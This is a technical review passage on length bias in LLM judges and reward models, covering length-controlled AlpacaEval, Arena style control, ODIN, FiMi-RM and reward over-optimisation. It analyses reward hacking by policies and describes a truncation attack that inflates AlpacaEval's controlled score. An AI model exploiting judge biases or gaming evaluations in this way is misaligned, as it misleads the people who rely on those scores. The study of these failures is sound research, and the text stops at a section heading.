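Researchers could test part of this without training a policy. Aouad and colleagues approximated the optimal policy by sampling 8,192 responses per prompt and weighting each by the exponential of its proxy score, then used the weights to compute gold reward and KL divergence. The same method could compare a linear and a saturating length bonus added to the same quality score, with everything else unchanged. It would cover only moderate pressure, because the KL divergence can't exceed 9.0 nats, the value when one response has all the weight. That is just enough to reach the peak in the linear model, but far below the 41 nats needed in the model with a plateau and a second flaw.

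## How does length-controlled evaluation separate length from quality?

Length-controlled evaluation estimates how often a model would beat a baseline if both wrote equally long answers. The evaluator fits a regression to existing comparisons to estimate how the judge's preference changes with the difference in length, then removes that effect from the result.

### The regression behind AlpacaEval's controlled score

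*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of length-controlled evaluation. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. For each pair of answers, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

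Dubois and colleagues predict each probability from three terms:

P(judge prefers m to b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline and σ is the logistic function. The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage. In the length term, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly the judge responds to the difference. The last term adjusts for the instruction x, since the baseline may be much better at coding, for example, than at other tasks.

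The fitting has two stages. A joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard estimates the instruction difficulties γ_x. A separate regression for each model then estimates its θ, φ and ψ with the difficulties held fixed, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones. The final step sets the length term to zero and averages over the instructions:

controlled win rate = 100 · average over x of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

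The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%.

In this invented example, the model term is 0.2, the length coefficient φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. The table compares the predicted win rates at three length differences with those from a linear length term with the same coefficient.

| Extra length, in standard deviations | With tanh | With a straight line |
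|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 69% | 73% |
| 3 | 73% | 93% |

The controlled win rate is the 55% in the top row. If a model's answers were all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, controlling for length would therefore lower its win rate from 69% to 55%.

### The saturation in the formula

The function tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so the correction treats the effect of length as saturating. Extra length can add at most φ to the log-odds of winning, which limits the win rate in the invented case to 73%.

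Dubois and colleagues justify using tanh only briefly, saying that length differences should have strongly diminishing returns. They don't compare it with a straight line or any other curve in the same regression. The win-rate properties don't require tanh either. As they point out, any length term preserves those properties if it is zero at equal lengths and changes sign when the two answers are swapped, and a straight line meets both conditions.

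The tanh term flattens as the length difference between two answers grows, whereas a saturating length bias flattens as each answer gets longer. Suppose a judge gives a bonus that rises with length up to 100 tokens and then stays constant. A 100-token answer gets a larger bonus than a 20-token one, but a 500-token answer gets the same bonus as a 420-token one. The difference is 80 tokens in both pairs, so the tanh term treats them alike. A linear length bias doesn't fit the formula either, because its effect on a comparison keeps growing in proportion to the difference. Among the measurements so far, the closest support for the formula comes from *PARIKSHA*, where the longer answer's win rate stayed near 60% for length differences of 40 to 100 words.

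### How well the correction works

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily verbosity could change the score by running the same models with three prompts: the standard one, a request for as much detail as possible, and a request for concise answers with all the necessary information.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: detailed |
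|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Their measure of gameability is the standard deviation of the win rate across the three prompts, relative to the win rate itself. Length control reduced this from 26% to 10% (the paper's text gives the first figure as 25%). The remaining variation isn't necessarily a fault, because a model told to be concise may leave out things that users need, and a good evaluation should reflect that.

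The correction also changed the leaderboard. One version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters compared with the baseline's 2,049, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Controlling for length raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The bootstrap p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so it wasn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. Arena's ranking is also an odd target for a length correction, since it didn't control for length at the time and its voters favour longer answers too. The higher correlation is therefore evidence that the controlled score agrees better with people's overall choices, but not that it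 isolates quality.

Length control can also be exploited deliberately. An attacker cuts all of a model's answers to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the short answers lose and the long ones win, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. Applied to GPT-4's answers, this attack produced a controlled win rate of 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first. The penalty reduced the attacked score to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw win rate.

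They also compared two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter answers, weighting the two equally. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average length difference.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gameability | Gain from the truncation attack |
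|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The length-balanced rate is so vulnerable because a few good, uncut answers can make up the entire longer group, which determines half the score.

### Ratios, straight lines and human votes

Other evaluators use the same general method but measure length differently. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on AI feedback with training on human feedback, fits a logistic regression to the ratio of the two answers' lengths and uses its prediction for answers of equal length. This lowered the AI-feedback model's win rate against a model with only supervised fine-tuning from 71% to 59% for summaries, but only from 63% to 61% for helpful dialogue. The paper notes that the method assumes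 the regression has learned the true relation between length and preference.

If a regression uses the plain ratio of the two answers' lengths, its result can depend on which model comes first, a problem AlpacaEval's formula avoids. When one answer is twice as long as the other, the ratio is 2 if the longer answer comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. Equal lengths give a ratio of 1, so the regression treats the same length difference as 1 in the first case and only 0.5 in the second.

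LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena began to control for length in human votes. Its length feature is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

This gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Swapping the answers only changes the sign. The feature also saturates, because it can never exceed 1. It equals tanh of half the logarithm of the length ratio, so it is AlpacaEval's curve applied to a different measure of length. LMSYS explains the choice with a similar example and does not report comparing different curves.

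LMSYS added this length feature and three counts of formatting elements to the Bradley-Terry regression that produces Arena's scores. After normalisation, length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the largest formatting coefficient was 0.031. Between two equally strong models, one unit of extra length would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 15th place. Claude 3 Opus gained two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone and eight when it controlled for formatting alone, so the size of a coefficient doesn't show how much a particular model will move.

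Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) still uses this approach, publishing its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the regression to emoji and emotional tone, and length kept nearly the same coefficient, at 0.238. In May 2026, Arena added terms for an answer's position on the screen and for models from the same organisation as the earlier part of the conversation, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival human-vote leaderboard that also controls for length, formatting and loading time.

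In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) use a linear control for length. They looked for features of answers, such as refusing a request, that affect the choices of three recent language-model judges. For each feature, they fitted a logistic regression that included the standardised difference in word count as a linear term. They then calculated how much the win rate would change if the feature were reversed while every pair kept its actual lengths.

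A feature's measured effect on the win rate depends on whether the length difference is set to zero or kept at its actual value. Suppose a feature adds 0.4 to the log-odds. Between equally long and otherwise equal answers, it raises the win rate from 50% to 60%. If the answer with the feature is also three standard deviations longer, and each standard deviation adds 0.8 to the log-odds, the feature raises the win rate only from 92% to 94%. With a linear length term, pairs with very unequal lengths can therefore make a feature look unimportant, because length alone pushes the win rate close to 0% or 100%. A saturating term would limit the effect of length in these pairs, so the feature would change the win rate more.

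### When a model writes almost no short answers

A regression can estimate the result at equal length only if its data include pairs of answers of roughly equal length. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to AlpacaEval in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Causal inference assumes positivity, which here means that every model must produce some short answers and some long ones. AlpacaEval doesn't check whether this holds.

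Suppose half of the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and win 69% of the time, while the other half are three standard deviations longer and win 73%. A tanh curve and a straight line in the log-odds both fit these rates exactly, but at equal length the curve predicts a win rate of 55% and the line predicts 67%. The data can't show which is right, so the controlled win rate depends on the choice of curve. If the model's answers were shorter than the baseline's as often as they were longer, and by the same amounts, any curve that treats the two directions symmetrically would give about the same controlled rate.

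The problem is worse when every answer is far longer. Between three and five standard deviations, tanh rises only from 0.995 to nearly 1, so the length term is nearly constant and the regression can hardly distinguish it from a general advantage of the model. The penalty on φ then pushes the regression to attribute the effect to the model. This penalty protects AlpacaEval against truncated answers, but here it would leave most of the reward for verbosity in the controlled score.

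D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate the answers of a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. The fine-tuned model's answers became 1,883 characters longer on average, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 7.0 points. Its best score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, rose by only 2.5 points. Another of their models gained 7.7 points on MixEval-Hard but only 5.1 on AlpacaEval.

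The evidence is suggestive at best. On a later edition of MixEval-Hard, the two models' best gains were much closer, at 5.1 and 6.0 points. The suspect model had also learned to imitate GPT-4 Turbo, the basis for AlpacaEval's judge, so the judge may have favoured its style. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also didn't report how many of its answers were as short as the baseline's, and that figure would settle whether positivity failed.

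They suggest prompting each model for shorter and longer answers to fill the gap. Arena's regression is less affected by the problem because it estimates a single length coefficient from the votes on all models. The adjustment for a model that only writes long answers can therefore rely on votes on other models, provided voters respond to length in the same way whichever model wrote the answer. AlpacaEval estimates φ separately for each model, so it can't use other models' answers to estimate the effect of length.

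### When length carries quality

The regression also doesn't show why longer answers win. If the judge in the invented case had no length bias, and the longer answers won because they were more complete, the win rates would be the same, and the controlled rate of 55% would understate how good the model's answers are. LMSYS describes its own analysis as observational for this reason. Its example is a worked explanation in a reasoning problem, which can make an answer both longer and better.

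Hu and colleagues compared the length-controlled win rate with people's choices for three kinds of GPT-4 answers. The table's last column uses their length-matched reference answers.

| GPT-4 answers | People, usual references | Judge, raw | Judge, controlled | People, length-matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
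| Quality-enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

When answers are compared with the usual references, the raw rate is closer than the controlled rate to people's choices in every row. Hu and colleagues count this against length control, but the test is unfair because people judged answers of unequal length, while the controlled rate tries to predict the result at equal length. The last column, which shows people's choices when lengths were similar, is a better benchmark. Compared with it, the controlled rate is about right for the detailed answers, 6 points too high for the concise ones and 10 points too low for the quality-enhanced ones. People still preferred the quality-enhanced answers at similar lengths, but the correction removed their entire advantage. The study was small and the length matching approximate, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

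*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) questions whether equal length is the right comparison. A request for information about a tennis player could deserve a few sentences or several pages, depending on where the user will read the answer. The paper therefore puts a word limit in each instruction. Answers that exceed the limit lose automatically, and a judge compares the rest with a baseline answer that also meets it. Length becomes part of the task, so there is no need to remove its effect afterwards with a regression. Even strong models did badly at first, and one version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time.

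The paper also shows that AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate still depends on length. By changing only the word limit, the researchers moved one model's rate between 23% and 29%, which they regard as evidence that the score can be manipulated. But some limits were only a tenth of the original length, and an answer cut that short may really be worse.

### What a controlled score shows about over-optimisation

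Tracking the controlled win rate during training would not reveal the over-optimisation point in the earlier worked model with a linear length bias, even if the correction were perfect. True reward in that model peaks at a multiplier of 3 because responses become too long. A perfectly controlled score compares answers as if they were equally long, so it measures only the part of quality unrelated to length, which keeps rising. The score would still be improving at a multiplier of 6, where true reward has fallen back to its starting level.

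Length control removes the undeserved reward for length from the score, but it also removes the harm of excessive length. A better judge that penalised overlong answers wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the regression could attribute the penalty to length and remove it, much as it removes the penalty for short answers in the truncation attack.

A controlled score can reveal harm unrelated to length, though perhaps too late. In the earlier model with a second flaw, such as excessive confidence, true reward under the linear length bias peaks at a multiplier of 2.4, or 6.5 nats. A perfectly controlled score would not peak until a multiplier of 8, or 72 nats. Developers who see a controlled score fall therefore have good reason to suspect that something other than length is getting worse, but they can't conclude from a rising score that users are better off.

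Positivity also becomes harder to satisfy as optimisation lengthens the answers. Suppose developers compare the optimised policy with its reference policy on 805 instructions, and the two answers in each pair have independent lengths. The calculated number of pairs in which the optimised answer is not longer falls quickly under the linear bias:

| Multiplier | Share of pairs | Expected number out of 805 |
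|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 400 |
| 1 | 24% | about 190 |
| 3 | 1.7% | about 14 |
| 6 | 0.001% | fewer than 1 |

At the peak in true reward, the regression would rely on about 14 such pairs. If the bias instead saturates at 250 tokens, about 125 would remain at the same multiplier, because the responses don't keep getting longer. A plateau in the reward model's length bias therefore also makes length-controlled evaluation more reliable.

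AlpacaEval's leaderboard contains one small real example of added optimisation pressure. It lists the system Samba-CoE-v0.2 both with and without best-of-16 sampling, which uses at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence. In Dubois and colleagues' table, best-of-16 raised the raw win rate from 21.8% to 27.0% and the length-controlled rate from 27.6% to 31.5%, while average length grew from 1,469 to 1,578 characters. About three-quarters of the gain remained after correcting for length, so length probably explains only a small part of it. However, two data points aren't enough to show where the win rate would peak.

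Finding the peak in true reward would require comparing many versions of the same policy, whose win rates often differ by only a point or two. The 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena is weak evidence that the metric can detect such small differences, because it comes from ranking 38 very different models. A raw win rate over 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points from random variation alone. Developers would also need people to rate the answers at the length users receive.

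## Does a curved correction work better than a straight one?

In most published comparisons, a curved correction, which follows the shape of the length bias, works better than a straight one, which subtracts the same amount for every token. The advantage is often small, and straight corrections achieve much of the improvement. In tests on mathematics, one curved method did worse than no correction.

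### Subtracting a fixed amount per token

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

corrected score = score − α · length.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) treat α as a constant that developers have to tune by trial and error, partly because the relation between reward and length keeps changing during training as the policy writes different responses.

A single value of α cannot cancel a saturating length bias. Suppose a reward model's length bonus rises evenly from 0 to 2 points over the first 100 tokens, then stays at 2. The best-fitting straight line through the five bonuses in this table rises by about 0.2 points per 100 tokens, a tenth as fast as the bonus rises over the first 100 tokens.

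| Length in tokens | Length bonus | After subtracting 0.2 per 100 tokens | After subtracting 2 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.6 | −2 |
| 300 | 2 | 1.4 | −4 |
| 400 | 2 | 1.2 | −6 |

The smaller penalty lowers the correlation between the bonus and length from 0.62 to −0.02, but it doesn't remove the bias. Going from 50 to 100 tokens still adds 0.9 points, and each further 100 tokens subtracts 0.2. A 400-token answer must therefore be more than 0.6 points better than a 100-token answer to score higher. The larger penalty removes the bias among short answers but takes 6 points from a 400-token one. Subtracting the curve would leave no length bonus at any length. Some overcorrection may be useful if long answers are too long, but α then reflects a preference for brevity and no longer estimates the bias.

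### Separate scores for length and quality

The method that gives *ODIN* its title builds the correction into the reward model's training. The reward model gets two output layers, or heads, on top of the same language model. One produces a quality score and the other a length score. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, so both scores help to predict people's choices. An extra loss term,

|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length),

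pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's towards 1. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so that they rely on different features of the response. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

Chen and colleagues trained such a model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Its quality score was almost uncorrelated with length (−0.03), and its overall accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy rose from 39% to 45% when people had chosen the shorter response, but fell from 87% to 82% when they had chosen the longer one. The remaining 37-point gap suggests that length, or something closely tied to it, still influenced many comparisons. People may also have had good reasons to choose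 the longer answers.

The researchers then trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared the best GPT-4 ratings each method reached at a given average length. A length penalty led to better ratings than the ordinary reward model, and ODIN led to better ratings than the penalty. They suggest that ODIN did better because a penalty can remove only linear correlation with length, whereas the Spearman correlation between ODIN's quality score and length was also close to zero.

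However, a Spearman correlation of zero doesn't rule out a curved bias. In the invented example, the bonus left after the smaller penalty rises steeply with length and then falls, yet its Spearman correlation with length is exactly zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore class ODIN, like the length penalty, as a linear method.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* uses its LOWESS curve, which estimates the average reward m(l) at each length, to correct scores without retraining the reward model. The corrected lead of response 1 over response 2 is

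r(y₁) − r(y₂) − [m(l₁) − m(l₂)].

This isolates quality only if none of the reward in m(l) reflects quality. The researchers therefore assume that the true difference in quality between two responses averages zero whatever their lengths. They also assume that the bias changes gradually with length and that the data include enough responses near every length. They acknowledge that the first assumption can fail, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer, so they multiply the curve by a constant γ, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full correction.

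They tested the method on 33 reward models, using the pairs of responses in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The absolute Spearman correlation between reward and length averaged 0.293 originally, 0.209 after a penalty of 0.001 points per character, and 0.023 after local regression. Three of the models show why the penalty did so little on average:

| Reward model | Original correlation | With penalty | With local regression |
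|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Eurus-7B | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| OffsetBias-8B | −0.04 | −0.30 | −0.04 |

The penalty happened to suit InternLM2, but it made no difference to Eurus, whose rewards vary by hundreds of points, and it gave OffsetBias a new bias toward short answers. Local regression adapts to each model's scale and to the direction of its bias. However, its correlations are near zero partly because the researchers fitted each curve to the same responses on which they measured the correlation. They also pooled responses to different prompts, and Fein and colleagues found that such a correction can leave the correlation within a single prompt unchanged.

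Accuracy on RewardBench gives a clearer comparison of straight and curved corrections. Local regression, the curved correction, raised the average score by 2.93 points, while the straight length penalty raised it by 2.18. When the researchers first rescaled every model's rewards to the same spread, the best penalty raised the score by 2.75 points. Most of the curve's advantage therefore came from adjusting to each model's scale, leaving 0.18 points for everything else, including the shape. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because the researchers chose the best of ten values of α on the benchmark itself.

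The exact shape of the curve hardly mattered either. The fraction of the data used in each local fit controls how closely the curve can follow bends. The average gain stayed between 2.68 and 2.97 points as this fraction varied from 10% to 100%.

RewardBench also favours shorter responses, since always picking the shorter one is right 60% of the time. The best results came from setting γ to 1.4, which subtracts more than the estimated bias and raised the average gain to 3.14 points. A higher score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a correction has isolated the bias.

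Local regression did much better than the penalty when eight of the reward models served as judges on AlpacaEval. Before correction, their gameability, or sensitivity to prompts for brevity or detail, averaged 30%. The penalty reduced it to 21% and local regression to 10%. A fixed penalty overcorrects a saturating bias most when answers differ greatly in length, and they differ more on AlpacaEval than on RewardBench. The result is consistent with that explanation, but differences in scale also contributed. For example, the penalty again had no effect on Eurus.

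### Training policies on the corrected scores

The same researchers used the corrected scores to choose training data for DPO. They took five responses to each of about 60,000 instructions and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They did this with two policies, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and two public reward models, FsfairX and GRM. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

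| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Uncorrected | Penalty | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama, GRM | 23.9% | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma, GRM | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

Local regression did better than the penalty in all four cases, by 1.4 to 4.2 points. But the penalty alone achieved 71% of local regression's average improvement over the uncorrected rewards. The penalty used the same α throughout, without rescaling the rewards, so some of the remaining difference may again come from the scale of the rewards.

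The two corrections also affected length differently. With the Llama policy, answers averaged about 1,990 characters under the penalty and about 1,860 under local regression. With Gemma, the penalty shortened answers to between 1,430 and 1,490 characters, below the 1,521 that Gemma wrote before DPO, while local regression gave about 1,790. The penalty seems to have overcorrected on Gemma, although only human ratings could show whether the answers became too short.

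On eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, the average scores under the two corrections differed by at most about one point. Local regression scored higher in three cases and the penalty in one. DPO lowered these scores, and both methods reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

### Training the reward model against its own curve

Zhao and colleagues also use their fitted curve to retrain the reward model, a method they call FiMi-RM. After the small network has learned the curve f(l), training alternates between the two models. The network trains for eight steps to fit the reward model's current bias, then the reward model trains for eight steps to remove it. The reward model minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus |ρ(r, f(l))|, the absolute correlation between its reward and the curve.

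Refitting the curve in turns matters because a reward model can become uncorrelated with the old curve while developing a length bias of a different shape. If the network fits the new trend each time, the process can stop only when no function of length predicts the reward, which is a stricter condition than having no linear correlation with length. In a best-of-8 test, freezing the curve after the first fit lowered the length-controlled win rate from 72.6% to 71.2%.

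The main comparison covers four kinds of reward model, with both best-of-8 and DPO. For DPO, each reward model relabelled 8,000 existing response pairs, marking the higher-scoring response in each as preferred. The win rates are length-controlled and compare each policy with the same model before optimisation.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, best-of-8 | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Gemma2-9B, best-of-8 | Gemma2-9B, DPO |
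|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 58.6% | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 69.2% | 57.7% | 62.7% | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 71.4% | 58.9% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 62.2% | 66.7% | 59.5% |

FiMi-RM has the highest win rate in every column, but the methods differ in more than the shape of the correction. The penalty leaves the reward model unchanged, ODIN adds a second head to it, and FiMi-RM retrains it against a target that changes during training.

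FiMi-RM also removed more of the bias. With Qwen, the gap between its accuracy on pairs where people chose the longer response and its accuracy on the other pairs was 8 points, compared with 19 for ODIN and 24 for the ordinary reward model. Its higher win rates could therefore come from the stronger correction rather than from the curved shape.

An ablation, which changed one part of the method at a time, comes closer to testing the shape alone. The researchers replaced the network with a straight line, f(l) = al + b, and repeated the best-of-8 test with Qwen. The table also includes three other ways of fitting the curve.

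| How FiMi-RM fits the bias | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network (the standard version) | 72.6% | 543 |
| Straight line | 71.7% | 501 |
| Plain multilayer network | 71.4% | 550 |
| Convolutional network | 71.2% | 516 |
| Polynomial | 67.1% | 722 |

The straight version's win rate was only 0.9 points below the full method's. It achieved 72% or 79% of the full method's gain, depending on whether the ordinary reward model's win rate was 69.25% or 68.25%, since the paper gives both figures. It also beat three of the four curved versions, and the polynomial did worse than no correction. Zhao and colleagues give no uncertainty for these win rates, and a difference of 0.9 points over 805 instructions could easily be chance.

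The straight version is also almost the same correction as ODIN's. Changing scale or offset doesn't affect the size of a correlation, so |ρ(r, al + b)| equals |ρ(r, l)| for any nonzero a. Training a and b therefore has no effect, and the reward model is just trained to avoid linear correlation with length, as ODIN's quality head is. The similar win rates of 71.7% and 71.4% are consistent with this.

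The researchers ran no such ablation for DPO, where FiMi-RM's lead over ODIN was larger with Qwen, at 3.3 points. It is therefore unclear how much of that lead comes from following the curve.

### Keeping a straight penalty as a safeguard

Zheng and colleagues combine a learned correction with a straight one for judges that score individual steps of mathematical solutions. Their method, CoLD (Counterfactually-Guided Length Debiasing), trains a network to estimate how much of a step's score comes from its length and wordiness. They add random noise to the network's input to make the step's correctness harder to detect. CoLD then subtracts both the estimated bias and a fixed penalty per token from the step's score.

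Learned estimates of length bias can level off on very long steps, and the linear penalty guards against this. Suppose the network was trained on steps of up to 200 tokens, and its estimate stays flat beyond that while the judge's real bias keeps growing. A policy could then raise its corrected score by writing 500-token steps. The linear penalty keeps growing with length, so it limits the gain even at lengths where the network has no data.

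The researchers tested what each part contributes by having Llama-3-70B write 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of difficult maths problems, and letting the judge choose one.

| Correction | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 |
| Penalty only | 43.2% | 495 |
| Bias estimator only | 44.8% | 525 |
| Penalty and estimator | 48.0% | 370 |
| Estimator, trained jointly with the judge | 48.2% | 495 |
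| Penalty and estimator, trained jointly with the judge | 49.2% | 313 |

Neither the penalty nor the estimator alone improved accuracy (elsewhere the paper gives the penalty's accuracy as 44.8%, also no improvement). Together they added 3.2 points, and joint training added a little more. Removing the penalty from the full method lowered accuracy by only one point but made the chosen solutions 58% longer, so the penalty mainly controls length. The test doesn't show that the penalty prevents failures on extremely long steps, because the paper doesn't report results for those steps separately.

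Zheng and colleagues also tried the local regression from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* on their judge. Accuracy on the same MATH500 solutions fell to 39.0%, from 44.8% with no correction. Local regression did worse than both a length penalty and no correction for all three policies they tested, on MATH500 and a second maths benchmark.

One likely explanation is that quality depends on length here, although the method assumes it doesn't. Zheng and colleagues note that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. If longer steps are more often correct, part of the average score at each length is deserved, and subtracting that average penalises good steps. A more accurate curve would not help in that case, because the error lies in treating the whole curve as bias.

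### Weak pressure and lost score differences

The best-of-8 tests involve very little optimisation. By the standard formula, choosing the best of eight responses uses at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats of KL divergence. In the earlier worked model with a linear length bias, true reward peaked at 9 nats. A higher win rate in these tests means the corrected reward model chooses better among responses the policy already writes, but it is little evidence of where true reward would start to fall under stronger optimisation.

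DPO can move a policy further, but its training labels record which response scored higher, not by how much. Suppose two equally good answers have 200 and 300 tokens. Under a linear length bias, the longer answer might score 1 point higher. On an almost flat part of a saturating curve, it might score 0.01 points higher. Both cases produce the same label, which marks the longer answer as preferred.

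An optimiser that used the scores themselves would treat these cases very differently. With β at 0.1, the value Zhao and colleagues used for DPO, a 1-point lead multiplies the longer answer's relative probability by about 22,000, but a 0.01-point lead multiplies it by only 1.1.

The labels preserve some of the curve's shape. Most pairs also differ in quality, and a small length bonus reverses fewer of those comparisons than a large one. Where the curve plateaus, the longer of two similar responses should win only about half the time. But the policy has to learn about the plateau from these mixed results. Pairs that include a response of under 100 tokens can also train it to favour longer responses, and this tendency may extend to lengths where the reward model gives no further bonus.

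Responses can therefore get longer even when the reward curve is flat. After DPO with the ordinary reward models, responses averaged 254 tokens for Qwen and 267 for Gemma, well past the 100-token bend. With best-of-8, they averaged 148 and 179. Some of the extra length may have been useful, so these averages don't prove that the labels caused the growth. With FiMi-RM's labels, the averages after DPO were 174 and 189 tokens.

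GRPO uses the sizes of score differences, at least within each group of responses. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen with GRPO, replacing the ordinary reward model with FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.8% to 67.4% and shortened responses from 1,285 to 999 characters. This 8.6-point gain is larger than any they found with best-of-8 or DPO, but they didn't test a straight correction with GRPO.

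Even GRPO doesn't preserve the full shape of the curve, because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. If the responses in a group are equally good and their scores differ only because of length, differences of 0.01 points on an almost flat part of the curve affect training as much as differences of a whole point on a steep part.

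## Does removing or limiting the reward for length delay over-optimisation?

Removing the reward for length does not reliably delay over-optimisation. In the most relevant experiments, quality still rose and then fell under a length-regularised form of DPO, and a length penalty made a GRPO policy less accurate. Limiting the whole reward worked better in several PPO runs, mainly by keeping quality high for longer. No published experiment appears to compare a linear length bias with a saturating one while keeping everything else the same.

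### A length penalty in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with and without a length regulariser. The regulariser comes from earlier work by Park and colleagues, who found that DPO kept making responses longer after their win rate had stopped improving.

The regularised version adds a length term to DPO's usual reward before comparing two responses:

β · ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α · length(y).

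Suppose α is 0.01 per token and the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one. The length term then accounts for 0.5 points of the chosen response's lead, and the policy has to learn only the rest. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the ideal solution is the same as if developers had subtracted α per token from the reward. The regulariser is therefore DPO's equivalent of a length penalty.

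The researchers used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from their main summarisation experiment and trained both versions on about 92,000 pairs of summaries under a range of KL budgets. GPT-4 Turbo again judged the results on 256 new posts.

The model over-optimised both with and without the length regulariser. The regulariser changed the win rate at a given KL divergence, but Rafailov and colleagues conclude that it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The regularised model had higher length-corrected win rates, but it did worse than the standard model in what they call the "lower KL constraint region". Elsewhere they use similar wording for weak constraints, which let the policy drift furthest. If they mean the same here, the regularised model did worse at high KL divergence, where over-optimisation is most severe.

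They don't give the KL divergence at which either version peaked, so it's unclear whether the peak moved. A small shift would be hard to detect anyway, because a win rate over 256 prompts has a standard error of up to 3.1 points. The judge may also have favoured longer summaries, which would disadvantage the regularised model in the uncorrected win rates.

Rafailov and colleagues take the result as evidence that DPO can exploit features other than length. They also find that length explains more of the log-ratio in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets, which supports the same conclusion. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference policy, relies on the simplest features first. If so, a length penalty would matter most at low KL divergence and have less effect on the errors that cause the later decline.

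However, they measured the share of variation that length explains, which can fall even as the effect of length grows. Suppose length and everything else each contribute a standard deviation of 1 to the log-ratio, so length explains 50% of the variation. If length's contribution doubles to 2 and the contribution of everything else grows to 4, length explains only 20%.

### How a penalty can bring the peak forward

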